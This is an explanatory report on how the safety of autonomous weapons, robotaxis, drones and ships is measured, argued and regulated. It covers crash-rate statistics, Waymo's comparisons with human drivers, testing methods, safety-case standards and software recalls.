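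Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets US military policy on autonomous weapons. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A drone that only homes in on a target chosen by its operator would normally count as semi-autonomous.

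The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon. Supporters value this flexibility because a missile defence system may have only seconds to respond. Critics object that the word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of judgement, and that a commander who decides before launch cannot account for someone who arrives afterwards.

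The directive partly addresses this objection. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A jammed drone cannot get that input, so it must end the attack. But an ambulance that arrives within the intended time and area would not trigger this rule.

The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems and a waiver for urgent military need. Reviewers have to consider whether operators could realistically disagree with the software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crews had authority to hold fire, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the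 system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

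## What tests and accident records can show

Officials who review autonomous weapons, and the companies and regulators that release driverless cars, need to know how often the software goes wrong. Testers can drive the cars and count the crashes, but they must cover an enormous distance to measure the rate of deaths.

### 275 million miles without a death

In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to demonstrate a lower rate. If the true rate is F deaths per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn). For 95% confidence, a car no safer than the average human driver must have at most a 5% chance of achieving the same record by luck. Setting e^(−Fn) to 0.05 gives

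n = −ln(0.05)/F = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death, even in a crash that somebody else caused, would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

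By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is almost the distance in the formula, but the company does not publish a separate death rate and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

The formula also assumes that the car's record is the only evidence of its safety. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions first, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to earlier confidence. It says that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence the developer could justify beforehand. For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car's death rate is 0.2 per 100 million miles, and think there is a 10% chance that it is 2. After 100 million miles without a death, they can be about 98% sure of the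 lower rate. Engineers who started out 50% sure would reach only 86%.

### Miles driven on old software

The calculation also treats F as constant, but a software update can change it. Waymo's August 2025 release made its cars resume driving too early after stopping for school buses, and no amount of testing with earlier releases could have revealed that fault.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so the fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the next six months. At that pace, a software release that stays in use for six weeks covers about 23 million miles. A fleet that caused deaths at the average rate for human drivers would have a 78% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

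Combining the miles from all releases gives more data but can hide a dangerous release. Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles at 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, then 10 million miles on a new release at 5 deaths per 100 million. The expected total is 1.75 deaths in 260 million miles, or 0.67 per 100 million. This is well below the human rate, even though the new release is more than four times as dangerous as a human driver.

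Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly group several versions of a technology, that most of its miles are recent, and that smaller groups would give less certain results. It relies on separate checks before each release to establish that the new software is safe. This approach is reasonable, but it means that the crash record mostly measures the average safety of past releases, and evidence that the current release is safe has to come from tests.

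### Replay and simulation

GlobalSpec lists the alternatives to road mileage that the two researchers' report suggested, including simulators, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies.

The cheapest test is to replay recorded drives. Engineers feed old sensor data into new software and check whether it detects a pedestrian or cones that the previous version missed. Replay works well for finding perception errors and confirming that an old error has not returned, but it is poor for testing decisions because the recording does not change in response to them. If the new software brakes at 2 m/s² where the old software did not brake, the car should be 9 m farther back after 3 s than in the recording. The recorded images then show the road from the wrong position, and a lorry behind the car, which had no reason to slow down in the recording, passes through the simulated car.

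A full simulation recalculates the scene as the car moves, so other vehicles can react. Engineers can also change the weather, the traffic or the position of a parked van and run the scene again. These tests can expose planners that brake too late, get stuck behind obstacles or keep switching between routes.

Sensors are the weak point of simulation. Many simulations skip them and give the planner a perfect list of objects, which leaves perception untested. Others calculate what a camera or lidar would record, but they may leave out drizzle, lens flare or reflections from polished walls. A simulator without false lidar echoes could not have reproduced the false landing detections that brought down two Amazon drones at Pendleton. ispace's tests of its Moon lander had a similar weakness because the simulated terrain was incomplete.

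More simulated runs do not close the gap between the simulator and the road. If a car passes 10,000 randomly chosen simulated scenes, its failure rate in such scenes is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. But if 1% of real scenes have a film of water on the lens, which the simulator leaves out, the real failure rate could be above 1%. Engineers can measure part of the gap by rebuilding a real scene in the simulator. If the software first recognises a pedestrian at 60 m on the road but at 85 m in the simulator, the simulated sensors are too good.

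Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes that kill people today, such as speeding, but it doesn't cover crashes that only software would cause.

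Simulation can also estimate what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) combines such simulated outcomes with real collisions from 6.1 million miles with trained operators aboard. The Waymo car ran into the back of another vehicle only once, in a simulated collision after the other driver cut in and immediately braked. The simulated outcomes depend on how other drivers would have reacted, which nobody observed.

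### Track tests, injected faults and searches for failure

Track tests use real sensors, brakes and road surfaces, usually with dummies instead of people. They can reveal sensor errors that a simulator leaves out, and they measure actual stopping distances. In Amazon's trial at Pendleton in February 2025, for example, a drone making a contingency landing came down on a cart. But each run takes time, and a few runs prove little. Twenty runs without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in that scene is below 14%. Scripted actors also behave more predictably than real traffic.

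In fault injection, engineers cause a fault on purpose, for example by freezing a camera, shifting a lidar's clock by 50 ms or adding a slow drift to the satellite position. They then record whether the software detects the fault, how long detection takes and what the vehicle does next. A test that dropped one image from the Ingenuity helicopter's camera stream might have revealed the timestamp fault before the sixth flight.

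Fault injection finds weaknesses in fallbacks and consistency checks, but only for faults that engineers think to try. With 50 possible faults there are 1,225 pairs, and running each pair in 1,000 scenes takes more than a million tests. Fault injection can also miss bad decisions by healthy components. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco had no broken part. Fault injection could have exposed its error only if engineers had injected a wrong conclusion, such as a frontal impact labelled as a side impact.

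A scenario search looks for failures automatically. Suppose a simulated cyclist crosses in front of a car, and the software can vary the cyclist's speed, starting point and timing. After each run, it records the smallest gap between the car and the cyclist. If a faster cyclist reduces the gap from 3 m to 1.5 m, the search tries other speeds nearby, and continues until the car hits the cyclist or the gap stops shrinking. If one combination in a million leads to a collision, random testing needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of finding one, while a good search may need a few hundred.

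The search deliberately creates unusual scenes, so the result does not show how common the failure is. To estimate that, engineers have to weight each run by how often its scene occurs in traffic relative to how often the search generates it. If the search generates a certain kind of cut-in 1,000 times as often as it occurs in traffic, each failure in that scene should count as a thousandth of a failure.

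The choice of score matters even more. A search for the smallest gap to another vehicle will miss a car that drives into an empty closed lane, because no other vehicle is near it. Engineers would have to score the distance to the line of cones instead, and to do that they must already have thought of lane closures.

### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison based on its 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are crashed vehicles per million miles, regardless of fault.

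| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The top row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58 from the benchmark. Allowing only for chance variation in the count, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get one. If three of those unknown cases were serious, the reduction would fall to 90%. The figure for crashes with any injury is more precise, with an interval of roughly 79% to 85%, because it is based on about 183 crashes against an expected 1,024.

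*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed version, covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Those that caused an injury were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

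Waymo's own researchers did that work, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, published one as a preprint in July 2026. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes by all companies' automated cars from 2021 to 2024, they counted 159 as at least possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles.

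Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and years. The ratio was 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40), and for injury crashes it was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo's cars very rarely rear-ended another vehicle. Other drivers also rear-ended them less often, with a ratio of 0.60, but the interval of 0.35 to 1.03 just includes no difference. For cyclists the ratio was 1.19, based on only three crashes, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69.

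### Disputes about the comparison

The most important choice is the human benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo also raises the rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that human drivers don't report.

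Both approaches are defensible, but they give results of different sizes. Adjusting the IIHS benchmark for unreported crashes in the same way raises it to about 1.9. Waymo's published San Francisco rate of 0.67 would then be 64% below the benchmark instead of 90%. This comparison is rough because the periods differ. Waymo's rate is still well below the benchmark, but the 90% figure is much less certain than its statistical interval implies.

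All these benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating such benchmarks does not make a driverless car "safe". Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance claims allow a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that also used newer human-driven cars with driver-assistance systems as a benchmark. Waymo's property-damage claims were 86% lower and its injury claims 90% lower than for those cars, almost the same as against all drivers (88% and 92%).

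Professional drivers would be another fair comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human-driven Uber and other ride-hail cars, but Waymo had then reported only about a million driverless pilot miles there. Waymo says public data on taxi and ride-hail crashes still doesn't cover enough outcomes.

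The roads differ too. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven few miles on freeways, so it excludes the freeways where they entered closed lanes. On surface streets, about half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit, so the effect on the crash rate is unknown. Darkness could affect the comparison in the opposite direction, since 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

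Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that somebody was hurt in 28% of more serious driverless-car crashes across all companies, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference. Waymo's best reply is that its reduction in airbag deployments is just as large, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

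The remaining dispute is about the data, because companies write the crash reports themselves. Jang had a language model read their descriptions of the crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only 7. Towing records are also misleading, because companies may tow a car after even a light knock if it cannot restart its automated system.

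However, the law requires companies to report crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat its calculations. Human drivers leave far more crashes unreported. The lack of mileage data is a more serious gap. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often other companies' cars crash.

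### An error that never appears in the crash rate

A car can have a low crash rate and still make the same routing mistake repeatedly. Waymo reported 24 entries into closed freeway lanes in 2026, none of which caused a collision. If each entry had carried a 1% chance of injuring somebody, the expected number of injury crashes would have risen by 0.24, against a total of about 183. Even if Waymo's comparison had included freeways, no statistical test could have detected an increase that small.

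The closed-lane entries also do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall, because such entries are a tiny part of all driving.

Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. For instance, a crash count does not include delays, such as an ambulance waiting behind a stopped robotaxi. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases do the same for human drivers. If someone swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a third vehicle, Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not include that crash.

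### Counting errors instead of crashes

Rule violations are the most direct measure of routing errors, provided that the opportunities to commit them are also counted. The formula that gave 275 million miles also applies here. If a fleet passes 3,000 lane closures without entering one, the rate at which it enters them is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A fleet that encounters 500 closures a day could repeat this test for every new release in six days.

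A car that fails to recognise a closure records neither the closure nor the violation, so the count of closures has to come from another source, such as road authorities' schedules or people who check a random sample of video.

Near misses are also far more common than crashes. They are often measured by time to collision, the distance between two road users divided by their closing speed. A car 10 m behind a cyclist and closing at 5 m/s has a time to collision of 2 s. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* argues for tracking minor collisions because they too are frequent, enough that 6.1 million miles could reveal moderate to large changes in their frequency.

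Minor events are useful only if their frequency rises and falls with that of serious ones. Close passes may not meet this condition, because software that reacts quickly may pass near people without much danger, and software that keeps its distance may still make a rare, deadly mistake. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes with other vehicles or fixed objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph, so a count of all contacts consists largely of gentle bumps.

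If companies published their cars' requests for remote help, the records could show which situations the software has difficulty handling. But a car may also make few requests because its software does not detect its own errors. The Waymo car in Austin requested help to determine whether the school bus had active signals, whereas mistaking a closed lane for an open one would not trigger a request. Companies would need to report both how often their cars requested help and how often they made errors without requesting it.

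Stops in traffic are easier for outsiders to observe. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the automated car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. Some of those stationary cars were probably waiting properly, and others may have been blocking a lane, but the crash data doesn't separate the two. Minutes of blocked traffic per 1,000 miles and the number of emergency vehicles delayed would be more informative.

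Trying to reduce only one of these numbers could make another worse. For example, cars that stop whenever the route is uncertain will rarely enter a closed lane but will often block the road.

### Drones and vessels

There appears to be no equivalent of these comparisons for delivery drones or unmanned vessels, with published distances, accident counts and a human benchmark.

Amazon's MK30 had at least six accidents between December 2024 and November 2025, three of them in tests. Nobody outside the company can calculate an accident rate without the number of flights. If all of Amazon's 5,000 or so test flights of its revised altitude sensing had been free of failures, that would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one flight in 1,700 fails. At that rate, a service that made 1,000 deliveries a day could still have a failure every other day.

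The right benchmark for a drone is also unclear. A van might deliver 100 parcels on one trip, while a drone carries one at a time, so which is safer could depend on whether accidents are counted per mile or per parcel. The two also endanger different people, mostly other road users for the van and people underneath for the drone.

Accidents per mile is a poor measure of safety for boats because it does not account for traffic. A survey boat may travel back and forth over one square kilometre of empty sea all day, while a ferry covers the same distance across a busy harbour. Accidents per encounter with another vessel would be a better measure, but an unmanned boat's records will omit encounters with ships it failed to detect.

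## Safety cases, approval and recall

Developers cannot wait to accumulate hundreds of millions of miles before carrying their first passenger, so they have to argue from tests, design and operating limits that the vehicle is safe enough. They usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case breaks this broad claim into smaller ones that engineers can test, and states the assumptions needed to apply the test results to real roads.

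### A safety case for closed lanes

A developer may want to claim that its car will not enter a closed lane, where it could hit road workers or a parked digger at freeway speed. No test can prove that this will never happen, so the developer has to choose a rate, such as fewer than one entry for every 1,000 closed lanes on the car's route. A fleet that met 500 closures a day could keep to that rate and still enter a closed lane about every other day, so the developer also has to justify the rate it chose.

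| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route planner avoids every closure listed in advance | Comparison of the closure feed with what survey crews find | The feed lists 90% of closures | Crews find many more unlisted closures |
| The software recognises 99.5% of unlisted closures in time | Replay and track tests with closures that the developers have not seen | The tested closures resemble the real ones | Video shows cars passing closure signs that the software ignored |
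| The planner stays out of 99.9% of the lanes it recognises as closed | Simulated scenes in which a lorry cuts in | Another option, such as slowing down, is always available | Cars repeatedly enter lanes that their own logs rate as closed |
| A car that enters anyway slows down and stops safely | Track tests that start inside a closure | The car detects that it is in a closure | A car drives through at full speed |

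The last row limits the harm from an entry but does not make one less likely. For the rate, only the 10% of closures missing from the feed matter:

0.1 × (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0006

That is about one closure in 1,700, which meets the target.

The weak point is the assumption that the tested closures resemble the unlisted ones. Road authorities can list planned work in advance, so the unlisted closures will mostly be sudden ones that police or fire crews mark with flares or a parked vehicle. If the developers tested mostly with cones, these are also the closures the software is most likely to miss. If it recognises only 90% of them, the car enters about one closure in 100.

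The developer should decide before release how many entries would defeat the overall claim. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a fleet that encountered 2,000 closures would make six or more entries less than 2% of the time. Without a limit fixed beforehand, the developer may be tempted to explain each entry as an exception.

Published proofs of safety also rest on assumptions. Müller, Jung and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on the subject in *Safeguarding autonomous systems*. One paper on avoiding collisions at roundabouts assumed that the car knew the exact position and speed of every other road user. Another assumed that its simulator never rated unsafe behaviour as safe. The mathematics may be sound in both papers, but a developer who cites either one has to show separately that its assumption holds on the road.

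A more basic weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system to be approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. A reviewer who is free to look for evidence against the safety case helps, if the developer hands over enough data to find it.

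### Broken parts and inadequate designs

Two international standards divide the hazards of a car's electronics by cause. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns harm from malfunctions such as a broken camera cable or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could prevent it. Harm is harder to prevent in a driverless car because nobody aboard can take the wheel. For the most dangerous hazards, the standard sets a target of less than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours. At that rate, a fleet of 4,000 cars driving ten hours a day would have one about every seven years.

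Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 24 times in 2026. In its recall reports, the company describes poor recognition and wrong priorities, not broken parts. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality, covers this kind of harm, in which the system works as built but its design is inadequate. According to Müller and colleagues, an earlier version of the standard added a view of the whole function to one centred on components.

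Under ISO 21448, engineers look for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that turn them into harm. For example, software that detects cones individually but does not join them into a line has a weakness that a night closure with cones 40 m apart may trigger. The standard sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the known hazardous ones by changing the design or the operating limits, and search for unknown ones by testing and driving. They cannot count the unknown ones directly, so they have to judge when to stop searching.

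UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists topics that the safety case must address or justify omitting, including maintenance, pedestrian behaviour and the limits of machine learning. It also requires an independent assessment, but it does not prescribe particular sensors or set a pass mark.

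UL 4600 also requires the developer to keep checking its claims after release, using safety performance indicators. In the closed-lane example, one indicator would be the share of unlisted closures that the software recognises. If that share fell to 98%, the developer would know that the argument had failed, even if no car had hit anyone. The assessor checks the argument and does not drive the car, so a company can satisfy the standard with a level of risk that other people would reject.

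### Control loops that go wrong with every part working

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, focuses on the commands that people and software give one another, whereas in a traditional hazard analysis, analysts consider how each component could fail. In STPA, analysts first define the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the control loops, with the commands and feedback in each, and identify when a command could be unsafe. Finally, they work out why a person or program might give such a command.

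A command can be unsafe in four ways, and driverless cars have supplied an example of each:

| Unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when the vehicle needs it | A Waymo car slowed for floodwater in San Antonio, but its software did not order a stop |
| Given when it causes harm | A Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | A Cruise car braked too late for an articulated bus |
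| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Waymo cars stopped for school buses, then ended the stop early |

STPA also covers control loops that include people. In Austin, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. A check of each component would find a working camera, a working network and a worker at the desk. Engineers using STPA would treat the answer "No" as a command that is unsafe while the bus's signals are active, then look for reasons a worker might give it. They could identify one such reason, a picture taken between two flashes of the lights, before any car encountered a school bus.

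The control loops can also include managers and regulators. For example, a company's command to resume freeway driving is unsafe if the company gives it before the cars can recognise closures.

STPA finds possible causes but does not estimate how likely they are, and its lists of causes get long. Müller and colleagues describe one team that used it on an autonomous ferry and another that automated part of the search. They point out that in both cases the method depends on a limited, fixed set of scenarios, so it does not adapt to scenarios outside that set.

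### Matching the evidence to a drone flight

The danger from a drone depends as much on where it flies as on how well it works. European aviation authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. The operator determines a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, then an air risk class, from a to d, based on the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. The two classes together determine a level from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator must provide stronger evidence about the drone's design, maintenance and crew.

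In version 2.5 of SORA, a drone up to 3 m across that flies at up to 35 m/s over a suburb with 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre has a ground risk class of 6. Low airspace over a town and away from airports normally starts in air risk class c, and together these classes give level V. A well-tested parachute can lower the ground class to 5 and the overall level to IV. If the operator flies the same drone over farmland with 5 to 50 people per square kilometre, the ground class is 4, the air class is normally b, and the level is III.

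Tying the required evidence to risk classes spares a crop-survey company from supplying the evidence that a city delivery service needs. But the classes mainly measure who could get hurt if the drone went out of control. The crane that two Amazon drones hit in Arizona did not change the number of people below or aircraft nearby, so it would not have raised the level of evidence required. Operators have to deal with new obstacles through their own procedures.

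### Who can stop a vehicle

A safety argument may satisfy the developer but not the authority that can ground the vehicle. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Rules | Status | Who can act, and on what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| US federal vehicle law | In force | NHTSA, for a safety defect or a breach of a federal standard |
| California's permits | New rules adopted on 28 April 2026, with some parts phased in | The state DMV, for a risk to public safety |
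| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law since May 2024; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | The national regulator, if a vehicle or company no longer meets the conditions of its authorisation |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Adopted on 24 June 2026 | National approval authorities, if a vehicle no longer conforms or is unsafe |
| FAA's proposed Part 108 | Not final on 3 December 2026 | The FAA, through the approvals it would issue |
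| IMO code for autonomous ships | Voluntary since 1 July 2026 | The ship's flag state, or a port state under existing ship-safety law |

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. They need no federal approval of the driving software before they put it on the road. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, the most serious within days. The agency can investigate these reports and order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety, though companies usually recall vehicles before the agency orders them to.

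California also requires permits. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to carry the public. Each test stage requires at least 50,000 miles for a car and 500,000 for a heavy truck. A car that enters a closed lane once every 100,000 miles on average has a 37% chance of completing both stages without entering one, which is why the state also requires a safety case.

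California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires "a comprehensive description" of the safety case, covering functional safety, the safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. The DMV may consult outside experts. Much of the rest of the application is self-certification. The company certifies, for example, that it keeps its maps up to date with changes to the road, that it is satisfied that the cars are safe, and that they will obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of people in the car or around it. The exception is sensible, but it does not specify how much danger from other traffic justifies entering a closed lane, a judgment that Waymo's software got wrong.

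California's main advantage is that it can act quickly after something goes wrong. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, two weeks before Cruise filed a recall over the crash in which its car dragged a woman. The 2026 rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size and speed, or restrict where and in what weather its cars operate, without suspending the whole permit. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that from 1 July, police could issue the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars broke a traffic law.

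The DMV used this narrower power to ban Waymo from freeways on 11 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV attached the ban to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, so the company could keep working on surface streets. A DMV spokesperson quoted in the Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dated the three entries near Burlingame to 5 November. If that date is right, the DMV acted within six days, and these entries came before Waymo's own restriction of 6 November and are separate from the three recorded on 9 November.

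Britain chose national authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act's safety principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than matching the average driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and a vehicle that travels without anyone in charge also needs a licensed operator. The regulator can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and the Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with passenger pilots from spring 2026.

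On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted two texts setting international rules for driverless cars. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies the official proposal as WP.29/2026/137, which covers cars, buses and lorries, and reports that the final amendments inserted the number 185. UN Regulations normally take at least six months to come into force, so approvals under this one are unlikely before 2027. The other text is a Global Technical Regulation, which suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. It has no effect on carmakers until a country writes it into national law.

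Both texts rely heavily on the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold. A fixed test would make companies' results easier to compare, but engineers could tune their software to pass it. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, with documented procedures for finding and controlling risks. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the technical regulation requires virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring after release. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the rules to help driverless vehicles reach British roads. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules are not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

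In the United States, drone flights beyond the operator's sight still depend largely on case-by-case permission. The proposed Part 108 rule would replace much of that with a standard process. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the FAA accepts. Operators would need training programmes, detailed records and cybersecurity measures, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and was supposed to finish the rule by 2 April 2026. It was still under federal review on 3 December, four days before a new deadline, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

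Part of the dispute is about right of way, which the proposal would often give to a drone over a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position. Many small aircraft have no transmitter. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that the FAA reopened comments on this point in January. FLYING reported that the private pilots' association used the Arizona crane crashes to argue for caution. The crashes are somewhat relevant, because a drone that fails to avoid a crane may also fail to avoid an aircraft that does not broadcast its position. However, detecting cranes and detecting aircraft require different sensors, and the crashes do not show how well a drone would detect an aircraft.

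At sea, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says the code sets goals for navigation, communications and remote operation, and keeps a human master responsible for the ship even if the master is ashore. Countries will try it out before the IMO drafts a mandatory version, which it expects to adopt by July 2030 and bring into force in January 2032.

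The code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, which generally excludes warships and cargo ships below 500 gross tonnage. It therefore won't cover most of today's small survey boats, or naval craft like the two that collided off California.

### How a software recall works

In a software recall, the vehicles usually stay where they are and receive an update over the mobile network, but the legal procedure is the same as for a faulty brake. A manufacturer must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that one exists. Because the deadline runs from that decision, a company that takes longer to decide has more time to report. Waymo's safety board decided on 8 June 2026 to recall cars that could drive into freeway construction zones, and NHTSA lists the company's report as arriving on 12 June. The first event listed in the report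 occurred on 11 April, 58 days before the decision.

An interim limit can protect people before a permanent remedy is ready. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, nearly three weeks before it decided on the recall. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the letter that acknowledged the recall, records this limit and describes the permanent remedy as still under development. The letter is dated 17 June, but according to Waymo's amended report to NHTSA, the company began installing the new software on 16 June and finished on 29 June.

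The amended report also mentions a better response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". A rolling police roadblock can occur outside a construction zone, so this part of the remedy may not have helped the car that tried to pass one in November.

After the update, the manufacturer must send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, which mainly count how many vehicles have received the remedy. This count is useful when private owners ignore recall letters, but Waymo owns its cars and updated all of them in two weeks. The count does not measure whether the new software works.

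NHTSA can check whether a remedy works by opening a recall query, as it did in November over Waymo's school-bus remedy, but by then a school term or more may have passed. A company could test the remedy earlier by counting how many closures its cars pass without entering while safety drivers are aboard. Waymo's amended report describes the new software but gives no such result.

### Approval before release or correction afterwards

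Faults can be corrected faster when software releases don't need prior approval. Waymo installed its school-bus fix across the fleet within 18 days of deciding on it. If a regulator had needed 60 days to approve each release, the cars would have kept the fault until at least the end of December 2025, unless the company had taken them off the road. Real traffic also produces situations that no examiner would think of. And if driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, every month of delay leaves more of the driving to people.

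But a recall comes only after something has gone wrong, and the people at risk, such as road workers and schoolchildren, have not agreed to take part in a test. The same 60-day review would also have delayed the August release that caused the school-bus problem. A reviewer who tested that release on a simulated bus with its stop arm out might have caught the error.

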